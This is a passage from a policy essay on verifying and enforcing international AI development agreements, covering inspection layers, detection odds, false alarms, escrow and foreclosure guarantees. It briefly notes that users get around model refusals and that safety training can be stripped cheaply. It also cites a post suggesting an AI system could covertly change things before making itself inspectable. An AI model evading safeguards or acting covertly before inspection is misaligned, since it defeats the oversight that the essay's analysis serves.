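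National intelligence agencies provide the last of the six layers, and they don't need the rival's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them instead of finding the violations itself. But a government may be unable to prove an accusation without exposing its source.

### What is ready now

The reports from RAND, Oxford and MIRI (Scher and Thiergart) agree that verification could soon rely on people and simple physical checks, but that the more technical methods need years of work.

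| Report | Usable now | Still needs research | Time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence, though their reliability is unclear | Chip security, taps and sensors | No single estimate |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Most other methods | Years, but probably under two to design and test one kind of hardware guarantee |
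| Harack and colleagues | Some agreements to pool or share resources, but not limits on data-centre computing | Special hardware in data centres and a centre that both sides trust | A few years of serious effort |

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early start because they think physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre whenever they want need fewer verification devices. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same chips and will not tolerate such visits, so they think a limit on data-centre computing cannot be verified today. The two groups therefore disagree more about how much intrusion governments will accept than about engineering.

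The agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than it seems. Aaron Scher worked on both the MIRI and Oxford reports, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford and RAND reports, so the three reports may share optimistic assumptions.

The hardware guarantee that could be ready first would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if someone opens it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate covers design and testing. Companies would still have to make the devices and fit them to the millions of existing chips.

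Some testing has begun. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot system to repeat calculations on one rack of Nvidia chips. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo sells its engineering work, so it has an interest in making the field look promising. Even if its pilot succeeds, it will cover only one rack, far short of the 100,000 chips in this example.

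### How the layers add up

If sensors alone catch 40% of violations, taps 50% and informants 60%, and each layer fails independently, a violation escapes all three with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. Together they catch 88%. With a prize of 100, a calculating rival complies if detection is at least 78% likely, so the three layers would be enough.

But if the cheat moves its training run to a secret site, it evades both the sensors and the taps. The chance of detection then depends on the informants alone and falls to 60%, which is too low. If the inspectors thought there was a 30% chance that the cheat had such a site, their average estimate of the chance of detection would still be about 80%. This should not reassure them much, because a cheat with a secret site would know it had one and would base its decision on the 60% figure.

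Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification largely independent, which seems overstated for the layers that rely on people. A security service that can hide a data centre can probably also keep its staff away from foreign inspectors. Adding a fourth kind of sensor would therefore help inspectors much less than a better way to track chips would.

The length of the secret run matters as much as the number of layers. If inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering the run each month, they have an 88% chance over three months (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875), but only a 50% chance if the run takes one month. To do the same work in one month, a cheating developer would need 300,000 chips, which would cost $9 billion and be harder to hide. But even if the extra chips raised the monthly chance of discovery to 70%, the developer would be less likely to be caught than in a three-month run.

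Inspectors also have to detect a training run early enough for the other side to respond. If the other side needs a month to stop the run, a discovery in the third month comes too late, so the chance of detecting a three-month run in time falls to 75%. For a one-month run, the chance is zero. Daley writes that detecting a run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants evidence from the chips during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

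### False alarms

More layers also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of the three independent layers has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a violation in any three-month period. If one alarm is enough for an accusation, an honest government has a 14% chance of being accused in each period.

Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a violation in any period. In 1,000 periods there would be 100 violations, and inspectors would catch 88 of them. They would also make 128 false accusations in the other 900 periods, so only 41% of their accusations would be right.

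False accusations also make honesty less valuable. In the earlier example, permanent restraint was worth 30 points to each side. If every false accusation ends the agreement and starts a race worth 10, and f is the chance of one in each period, restraint is worth V, where

V = 3 + 0.9[(1 − f)V + 10f].

At f = 14%, restraint is worth only about 19. A rival tempted by a prize of 100 would then comply only if detection were at least 90% likely, up from 78%, so the inspectors' 88% chance of detection is no longer enough.

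They could wait until two layers agree, or investigate each alarm before accusing anyone. The last line of the table assumes that an investigation confirms 95% of real violations and clears 90% of false alarms.

| Basis for an accusation | Violations caught | False accusations per honest period | Accusations that are right | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from any layer | 88% | 14% | 41% | 90% |
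| Alarms from two layers | 50% | 0.7% | 88% | 79% |
| Any alarm, confirmed by an investigation | 84% | 1.4% | 87% | 80% |

Only the investigation catches enough cheating to deter a calculating rival. Baker and colleagues propose a similar process. Inspectors who find ambiguous evidence would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring of the suspicious site, and could later ask it to stop using its chips temporarily. But an investigation requires more access than routine monitoring, and it takes time, which a cheater can use to finish training.

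### Why honest governments refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the common explanation for this rarity, fear that a rival will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. A full explanation also has to account for why states so often keep inspectors out.

Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that inspectors see enough to make cheating likely to fail. The security requirement is that what they learn doesn't give the inspecting side too large a military advantage. If every inspection good enough to catch cheating also reveals too much, no agreement can satisfy both sides.

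The earlier example of a leader and a rival dividing something worth 100 shows roughly how much inspectors can learn before the rival would refuse to admit them. In a fight, the leader expected to get 50 and the rival 40, with the other 10 destroyed. If the leader's inspectors learn where the rival's data centres are, how to disable them and which ones serve its army, this knowledge might raise the leader's prospects in a fight by x points and lower the rival's by the same amount. The leader would then expect 50 + x from fighting, so it could credibly promise the rival no more than 50 − x. The rival expects 40 if it keeps the inspectors out, so it will let them in only if x is at most 10.

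This is Powell's commitment problem again, with inspectors causing the shift in power. A rival that did not intend to cheat would still refuse an inspection that shifted power by 15 points.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arms spending over the past two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein feared looking weak to Iran, and he also feared that the Americans would use the inspectors' findings to organise his overthrow. Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections needed for a broad limit on arms because they would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it did not trust Germany. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each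 side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

In Coe and Vaynman's main model, only one side might arm, though they show in an appendix that the main results hold if both can. Inspectors in the model can miss cheating but never make false accusations. Adding false alarms would probably make agreement harder, since inspectors would need more access to resolve them.

AI data centres seem likely to have a severe version of this problem, because the same chips can train a commercial model and analyse intelligence. But a government can move its military work to separate buildings before it admits inspectors, which would have been much harder for a country whose whole army was open to inspection. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the closed buildings didn't contain any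 missing chips.

### The dispute over three or seven inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests before settling for the 1963 treaty, which still allowed underground tests. The Americans wanted to visit the sites of tremors that might have been secret explosions. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the wording of the treaty, and they never resolved these differences.

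Daley points out that neither number in the dispute came from a technical expert, and simple arithmetic shows why neither could have. Suppose instruments leave 20 tremors a year unexplained, and three of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have a 40% chance of finding at least one test and seven visits have a 75% chance. With 100 unexplained tremors and still three tests, the chances fall to 9% and 20%. Whether the extra four visits mattered therefore depended on how many tremors the instruments could not explain and on how much risk each government would accept.

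Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Gallagher argues that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political decision. Scientists can estimate what cheating the instruments will miss, but governments have to decide how much of it they can tolerate.

Opponents of a ban also exploited the uncertainty. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Experts accepted this but disagreed about how easily a state could build the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other signs. Opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult concealment was and how much a state would lose if caught.

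Coe and Vaynman think domestic opponents of an agreement have an effective argument because the other side refuses the inspections that would answer it, so domestic politics does not explain the failures by itself. The two explanations fit together fairly well in 1963. Soviet fear of espionage kept the number of inspections low, and American politicians then had to decide whether that number was enough.

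An AI agreement would probably face a similar dispute. Negotiators would have to decide the smallest secret training run that inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it, and with what probability. An American senator who opposed the agreement could always describe a slightly smaller run, spread over more sites, that would escape detection. Some of these objections would reveal real weaknesses, while others would be attempts to defeat the agreement.

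### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that these problems can reinforce each other. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see. The inspectors are then less certain that it is complying, so the agreement's opponents in the other country demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage.

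Better technology may not break this cycle, because the same AI tools that detect a secret training run can find other things in the monitoring records. The timing of a laboratory's reports may show how often it runs experiments, and chip downtime may show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these records with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. The inspected government also has to worry about what future AI will be able to find in the records it hands over.

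For example, suppose the inspected side will accept monitoring only if it shifts power by no more than 10 points. The old system shifts power by 6 points, but its 60% chance of catching a cheat is too low to support an agreement. A new system raises that chance to 88%, which is high enough, but it shifts power by 12 points, so the inspected side would reject it.

Daley doesn't measure how strong the effect is, and it doesn't always have to occur. The result would be different if the new system leaked only 8 points. His argument is best read as a warning that negotiators should judge a monitoring system by how much else it reveals as well as by its detection rate.

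### Ways to reveal less

Daley wants monitoring systems to have a property he calls filterability. Such a system separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party check what the inspectors collected and kept.

The INF Treaty is a partial example. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors used neutron detectors to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. They add that nobody has a comparably objective measurement for harmful behaviour by an AI system. Checking a limit on training runs requires less, since inspectors have to establish only how much computation took place.

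For AI, the closest equivalent is a small data centre that both sides trust. The inspecting side would supply, guard and operate the computers, while the inspected side would control everything that left the building, including people, cables and radio signals. The inspected side could bring in the records of a training run, let the inspectors' programs repeat part of it, and allow only "pass" or "fail" to leave. A thousand answers a year would contain only 1,000 bits of information, while the files of a large model contain trillions, so the inspectors could not steal the model this way. The timing of the answers might reveal something about the laboratory's schedule.

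Parts of this kind of verification already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. Daley also cites recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks. He cautions that this does not prove the methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state, and that they can't limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

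Both sides also have to trust the equipment. A government might suspect that a rival's sensor is a spying device, while the rival might suspect that the government has tampered with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that engineers from both sides design the security hardware together and justify every choice, so that a hidden weakness is harder to introduce. If they can't cooperate that closely, each side could make its own processor to the same specification, and the device would shut down if the two processors gave different answers. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from perhaps 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

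Inspectors would also take finished devices apart to look for tampering. If they examined a random one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If a cheat had tampered with all 100,000 of its devices, they would almost certainly examine a compromised one. Sampling therefore protects well against a large secret training run. But a spy who wants to copy a powerful model out of a protected data centre may need to compromise only one device, and the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of choosing it.

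The remaining reply is to test the methods together before governments commit to a position. From the 1970s, the international Group of Scientific Experts spent about two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators used many of its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley thinks AI needs something much faster, perhaps starting with separate national exercises that use the same tests. He suggests that the testers agree in advance on how a cheat might behave, then publish their conclusions and error rates without explaining how to evade the equipment.

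An opponent who claimed that a small secret training run could escape detection would then have to dispute a measured error rate. The Soviet Union and the United States had no such agreed figure in 1963. Neither government could have used it alone to decide how many inspections to accept, but it might have made the choice between three and seven easier.

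## Making one's own restraint believable

Inspectors can tell a rival what a leading developer's chips are doing today, but not what the developer's government will do once its AI is far ahead of everyone else's. A rival that expects that government to abuse its power may attack before then. A government in the lead therefore has its own reason to prove that it would not do so, even if it does not want to slow down.

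Patell and Guest assume the United States leads in AI and ask how it could commit itself never to threaten another country's survival, even if AI gave it the means. They call such a threat "trampling" and the strategy of committing against it "restraint". A restrained United States could still build the most powerful AI and grow rich from it, so a leader would give up less through restraint than by halting development or capping training compute.

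Patell and Guest don't mean the strategy's name to imply that it is the best way to avoid a war. They doubt that it could fully reassure a rival that was sure that the United States would gain, and wanted to use, a decisive strategic advantage. Real rivals are probably less certain, and a rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs reassurance only for those years.

### Promises that must outlast a change in power

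A promise made now has to hold even after the leader becomes much stronger, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A $100 billion fine would hurt the United States today, but if AI made its economy ten times larger, the fine would be only a tenth as large relative to its income. A rival could also infer less from its past conduct, because a government that respects other countries while they can hit back may treat them differently when they can't.

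The type shift problem adds to this difficulty. Patell and Guest suspect that rivals will expect the leader's aims to worsen, because no official has ever had to resist the temptation of so much power.

In an appendix, they work out how much of this risk a rival will tolerate. Let p be the chance that a well-meaning leader turns aggressive before it becomes dominant, c the rival's cost of fighting a preventive war, and V the rival's loss if the leader tramples it. The rival holds back only if

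p ≤ c / V.

In the payoffs used to test an agreement, mutual restraint is worth 30 points to the rival, an open race 10, and falling victim to a successful cheat −100. If a confrontation is as bad as an open race, it leaves the rival 20 points worse off than mutual restraint would, while falling victim to a cheat leaves it 130 points worse off. The limit on p is then 20/130, or 15%. If there is a 10% chance each year that the leader turns aggressive, the total risk is 10% after one year and 19% after two. Even a rival certain of the leader's present intentions would therefore accept a wait of one year but not two. If a confrontation is instead worth −20 points to the rival, the limit rises to 38% and it would accept a wait of four years.

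The formula assumes that a leader that turns aggressive will attack, but elsewhere in the same model, a large enough penalty deters even an aggressive leader. A change of aims is therefore dangerous only if the penalty is too small to deter the new government, which is a good reason to look for penalties that work whoever is in office.

### Four kinds of costly signal

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals by when a government incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. Fearon described two of the four mechanisms, sunk costs and tied hands, in 1997, and Quek added the other two.

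| | Owed whatever the leader does later | Depends on what the leader does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost, such as money spent on a goodwill gesture | Reducible cost, such as a deposit that the leader gets back if it behaves well |
| Paid later | Installment cost, such as yearly funding for foreign inspectors | Tied hands, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

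Quek's own examples are about showing a willingness to fight. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now, but the shelters partly make up for that cost if war comes, because fewer of its people die. This makes its threat to fight more believable. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that the leader recovers its costs by not attacking.

Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory and that its signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 10 made the threat more convincing than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. With reducible costs, even a cost of 2 made it more convincing.

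This is encouraging for deposits, and Israeli legislators also seem to respond to costly signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of the Knesset judged another country's resolve. But these experiments tested threats, and a promise of restraint is harder to prove by spending money.

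### Why a patient maximalist would copy the payment

Spending money on a threat can show that a government means it, because a government that cares more about a territory will pay more to keep it and is also more likely to fight for it. Spending money on a promise of restraint is weaker evidence of sincerity, because the government with the most to gain from being believed is the one that plans to break its word.

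In the shared payoffs, a leader that is a security seeker gets 30 points if its rival believes it and 10 if the rival starts a confrontation, so it would give up as many as 20 points to be believed. A maximalist that wins the rival's trust and later exploits its lead gets 100, so it would give up as many as 90. The rival can't tell the two apart if the leader gives up 15 points, since both types would do that. It should worry if the leader gives up 50, because only a maximalist would find that worthwhile.

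Patell and Guest prove that, in their model, no sunk cost can distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one, because the restrained leader would also refuse to make any payment large enough to deter the aggressive one. Destroying missiles under the INF Treaty was better evidence of Soviet restraint than spending money would have been, because it also reduced the Soviet Union's ability to attack.

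Installments have the same weakness. If a leader promises to spend 2 points on foreign inspectors in every period, the total cost at a discount factor of 0.9 is 20 points. Patell and Guest assume that the leader pays in full whatever happens, so a maximalist would pay the same amount. Quek points out that a government may be able to stop paying. A maximalist that expected to win after five periods and then stop paying would expect to spend only about 8 points, less than half as much as an honest leader.

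Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they make breaking the promise worse for the leader than keeping it. In the model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain, which is 70 points with the shared payoffs (100 minus 30). Both kinds of leader would then make the promise and keep it, so the rival would be safe even though it would learn nothing about the leader's aims. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars had often confused revealing intentions with binding a government to a course of action.

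Patell and Guest found one case in which tied hands would also reveal the leader's aims. An aggressive leader must fear losing its advantage so much that it would rather fight at once than leave that advantage unused. The penalty must also exceed the leader's gain plus its loss from a confrontation, which total 90 points in this example. A maximalist would then refuse to make the promise. That combination seems too unusual to rely on.

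### What an escrow would have to hold

One way to create a large enough penalty is an escrow, in which a neutral third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. A deposit worth 70 points would be enough if the leader were certain to lose it for breaking the promise. But the holder might not notice the breach in time, or might be too frightened to act. If the leader would lose the deposit only half the time, it must be worth 140 points. If a victorious leader would lose it only one time in ten, it must be worth 700.

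Those are very large sums, since keeping the promise forever is worth only 30 points to the leader. They also grow with the prize. If the prize is 1,000, the leader gains 970 by cheating, so the deposit would have to be worth 1,940 if cheating carried a 50% chance of losing it.

A large deposit can also deter an honest leader. If there is a 5% chance that the holder will wrongly confiscate it, a deposit of 140 points carries an expected loss of 7. That leaves the leader with 23 from the agreement, still more than the 10 it gets from an open race. With a deposit of 700, the expected loss is 35, and the leader would do better to race. A deposit is therefore useful only if the holder can act against a dominant state and avoid mistakes.

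Patell and Guest also find it difficult to decide when the deposit should be returned. If the date is fixed, an aggressive leader can wait until it has its property back and then attack. They suggest using AI chips as the deposit instead, housed in a country where the United States has little control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely for as long as they liked, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Chips would probably be a better deposit than money, because losing them would also weaken the AI systems on which the American advantage depended.

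An aggressive leader might try to take the chips by force. To succeed, the leader would have to attack the host and the leader's own main target at the same time, since the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of trouble. But the host would need the nerve to do this to a country that might soon be able to destroy it.

Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, which would not depend on whether a host dared to impose them. For example, a device might cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The Iran nuclear deal is a partial precedent. Any party could report a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month.

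Iran could not prevent this, but a dominant United States might be able to disable the device first. An enemy could also fake the evidence that triggers it. Letting governments cancel the penalty would reduce the danger of a false alarm but give a dominant state an obvious way to escape it.

### Making an attack impossible

Some commitments might work without any penalty for breaking them. Patell and Guest call an action a foreclosure guarantee if it makes trampling extremely difficult or impossible, even for a leader that later wants to do it. The leader could build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, such as the ability to design revolutionary weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them against another country, whoever gives the order.

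Developers today can't be very confident that a model will refuse a request or that they have withheld dangerous abilities from it. Users often find ways around refusals, and dangerous abilities may develop as a by-product of general ability. Even a model that never worked on weapons could help invent a material or a manufacturing method that soldiers later used. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this would also prevent a lot of useful research.

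To make the guarantee believable, the leader would then have to prove to its rival that each declared system had the promised limits, that nobody had since removed them, and that there were no secret systems without them. Anyone who has a model's files can often undo its safety training cheaply. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, adds that advanced AI systems may be as hard to read as human brains. According to the post, even a system that redesigned itself to be easy to inspect might have secretly changed something in the outside world beforehand.

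Guarantees also have to survive the training of new models, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Patell and Guest suggest that a system could refuse to help create any successor that lacked the same guarantee. This method would have to be extremely reliable. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the chance that it survives ten generations is only 60%. Raising that to 95% would require each generation to have a 99.5% chance of passing it on. If a new model were built every six months, ten generations would take five years.

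A system that always passed on its rules could also be dangerous. It would be hard to correct if the rules turned out to be wrong, and someone could use the same technique to make malicious rules permanent.

Limits on weapons may be more practical if they are simple. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can be used only for defence. Such a weapon would have to determine whether an enemy had attacked, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would only have to detect its own location. That is easier to check, but it would reassure the rival only if such weapons made up most of the leader's arsenal and the leader was not secretly building others.

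A rival may also want more than a promise that it will survive. In *Part III* of their series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish guarantees of sovereignty from guarantees about the balance of power. With a sovereignty guarantee, the leading country promises not to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents or deploy threatening new weapons, but its economy and technology can keep pulling ahead. A balance-of-power guarantee means accepting limits on that lead, for example by sharing its best models or giving rivals a veto over new training runs.

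Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer offering restraint and laggards to prefer limits on the lead itself. Nobody can list in advance every technology that might defeat a nuclear deterrent, and by the time one appeared, the laggard would be too weak to bargain over it. A leader that offers only restraint should therefore expect laggards to demand limits on its lead early, while they still have the power to insist.

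### Smaller steps that might still be enough

The United States could take some weaker measures without new technology. Regular diplomacy would give a rival a little evidence about American aims and keep that evidence current, which helps with the type shift problem. The government could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave.

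Patell and Guest discuss American law in the most detail. Presidents have often used force without asking Congress. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits such operations to 60 days. A stronger role for Congress would make a surprise attack harder to order and politically riskier, but much would depend on the law's wording. A bill introduced in 2014 applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by AI systems that was over in an hour.

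Covert action is a larger loophole. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving an operation and before it starts. But a president who claims extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members, and can keep the information from the full committees indefinitely by renewing the claim after 180 days. Patell and Guest suggest removing that exception and overseeing the most secret weapons programmes more strictly. They warn that new rules for AI weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were close and make it more afraid.

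No single measure of this kind would stop a determined maximalist, and a later government could reverse most of them. They could still matter to an undecided rival. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 60% chance that it would then trample China. Together, these estimates give an 18% chance of being trampled, above the 15% limit worked out earlier. If modest measures lowered the last estimate from 60% to 40%, the total would fall to 12% and China would do better to wait.

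### Whether past conduct predicts future conduct

A government that has kept its past promises might hope that its reputation will help make its restraint believable. Political scientists disagree about how much reputations matter, although much of their debate has been about reputations for resolve, meaning a willingness to fight.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that leaders in a crisis judge an opponent's threats by its present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it has backed down before. Between 1958 and 1961, Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to leave Berlin, then let the deadlines pass. According to Press, American and British officials kept taking his threats seriously because Soviet power was growing.

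Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagreed in a 2015 article, *Revisiting Reputation*. They pointed out that leaders often learn about an opponent's interests from its past conduct, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Studying only crises also misses the challenges that never happened because a state had a strong reputation. In statistics on disputes between states, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Their evidence seems better suited to judging whether reputations prevent disputes, but Press may still be right about what leaders discuss once a crisis has begun.

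Michael Tomz studied a reputation closer to the one an arms control partner needs. In a 2007 book on three centuries of government borrowing, he found that investors charged untested borrowers more interest than governments that had repaid reliably, and lowered the rates for new borrowers that proved reliable. This is good evidence that a record of keeping promises can be valuable. But Tomz's borrowers faced similar temptations each time. A government's record of respecting missile limits is weaker evidence that it would refuse a chance to dominate the world, because it has never had to do so.

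Power makes a promise of restraint less believable. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that China had made a demand backed by a threat, then asked whether China would keep contesting the American military presence even if the United States gave in. People trusted China less if it was more powerful, but trusted it more if it had a reputation for restraint. The estimated effect of reputation (0.34 on the survey's scale) was nearly twice as large as that of power (−0.18). A good record may therefore offset some growth in power, though the survey did not describe a country with anything like a decisive advantage.

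A reputation can also belong to a leader instead of a country. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* describes how Ronald Reagan's dismissal of striking air traffic controllers in 1981, a purely domestic decision, impressed Soviet officials. If foreigners trust a president personally, much of that trust will disappear when the president leaves office. The same is true of trust in company heads, whose firms have begun to build records of keeping or changing their safety promises.

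### Audience costs and the last prize

Public promises can also create audience costs, the penalties that voters or other governments impose on a leader who breaks a commitment. In survey experiments published in 2007, Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. However, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had been crucial in any of them.

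There is less evidence about promises of restraint. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that suggests audience costs can make these promises credible too. But they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Their doubt seems justified, because many Republicans supported Trump's withdrawal from the Iran deal while Iran was complying with it.

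Foreign governments have more reason to object, but they can punish a promise-breaker only if it still needs them. Suppose good relations with other countries are worth 2 points per period to the leader, or 20 in total, and it would lose them all by breaking its word. That loss would deter it from breaking a promise to gain 10 points, but not to gain 70. If victory also made half of those relationships unnecessary, it would lose only 10 points.

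Reputation can hold borrowers to their promises because a government that defaults on its debts will probably want to borrow again. But a state that won a decisive strategic advantage might never need another treaty. Patell and Guest think it would still lose something, because ruling through fear is less attractive than leading a prosperous world with willing partners, but they consider this too little to make a promise credible by itself. Reputation is therefore most useful if leads are short and rivals expect to need each other again.

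### Whether reassurance gives too much away

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a preventive war with a country such as China would be extremely damaging even if the Americans won. This is their reply to critics who may object that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries, least of all by giving up power it has worked to gain. The United States showed similar restraint during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

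Reassurance can also make American threats more effective. In a study of the Iranian nuclear talks, summarised in the Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), Reid Pauly argues, like Schelling, that a threat needs a credible assurance.

Patell and Guest's reply is convincing for a leader that doesn't want to dominate its rivals. Such a leader lowers the risk of war by giving up an option it would not have used, although it may lose some bargaining power. A maximalist has much more to lose. In the shared payoffs, it gets 30 points if it binds itself, 100 if it dominates its rival, and 10 if the rival confronts it first. It would bind itself only if it thought the chance of confrontation was above 78%. Whether American officials would accept restraint therefore depends on what they mean by "global dominance".

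A more practical worry is that a government that can bind itself may face further demands. If the United States could prove that it would respect China's borders, Beijing might next ask for proof that it would never use AI to help Taiwan. Patell and Guest recognise this danger and recommend developing commitments that suit narrow, reasonable demands such as respect for sovereignty. Those limits would be hard to choose because China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and the United States may want to use its most advanced AI to defend the island.

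## Deterring and answering a breach

The tests of an agreement described so far are based on the assumption that a cheat loses what it hoped to gain whenever inspectors catch it in time. That happens only if the other government acts on what the inspectors find. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, raised this problem for nuclear arms control in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?* He argued that a state tempted to cheat has to consider both whether its rival would discover the violation and how the rival would then respond.

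Suppose inspectors have an 88% chance of catching a secret training run in time, but their government acts on only 80% of what they find. A rival that cheats then has about a 70% chance of losing its prize. Deterring a rival tempted by a prize of 100 requires a 78% chance, so the inspections would be good enough if the government always acted on the findings, but they aren't when it acts on only 80%.

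### From an alarm to a finding

A government that suspects a breach normally begins by asking for an explanation, since many alarms have innocent causes. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site that the other side may never have declared. The injured side chooses a response only after the inspectors have reported and the parties or a joint body have decided whether there was a breach.

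The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the strictest versions of this procedure. A member can't refuse a challenge inspection and must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it may cover sensitive equipment. The convention's executive council can cancel a request only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Yet by 2025 no member had demanded such an inspection. The accuser would have to reveal some of what it knew, and it would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

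The same procedure could be too slow for AI. In the earlier example, a cheat secretly trained a model on 100,000 chips in three months, or about 13 weeks. If an alarm came after four weeks, and the explanation, inspection and finding took a week each, the injured government would have six weeks left to respond before training finished. With 300,000 chips, the cheat would finish in about 30 days. If the alarm came after ten days, the three-week procedure would end just after the training did.

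Negotiators could solve much of this by requiring the accused party to pause the disputed work during the investigation. The pause would cost an honest party fairly little. If the 100,000 chips cost $3 billion and last about five years, leaving them idle for three weeks wastes about $35 million, which the accuser could agree to pay if it was wrong. Refusing to pause would also give the rival useful evidence. But the pause works only if inspectors know which chips to watch, so it does little about a site they can't find.

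The parties may also disagree about whether a breach occurred. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Soviet officials said this one was for tracking spacecraft. The two governments had a joint commission for such disputes, but neither could outvote the other. The United States declared a violation on its own authority and refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviets dismantled the radar. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the breach.

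The Americans could wait six years because an unfinished radar could not decide a war. A joint American and Chinese body would probably reach the same deadlock over a training run, but it would have only weeks to resolve it. An AI agreement should therefore let each government respond alone after a fixed number of days, provided it first shows the other side its evidence.

### Responses that fit the breach

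A government that can only tolerate a breach or end the agreement will often tolerate it. In the shared payoffs, the injured side loses 20 points by ending the agreement, since mutual restraint is worth 30 and an open race 10. If it loses only 5 points from a small violation, its threat to end the agreement is hard to believe, and the rival can get away with a series of small violations. A threat of a penalty that makes the violator lose 8 points and the injured side 2 is much easier to believe.

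| Response | Would the rival believe the threat? | Would it work within three months? |
|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Yes, since it costs the accuser little | Only if the rival admits the inspectors |
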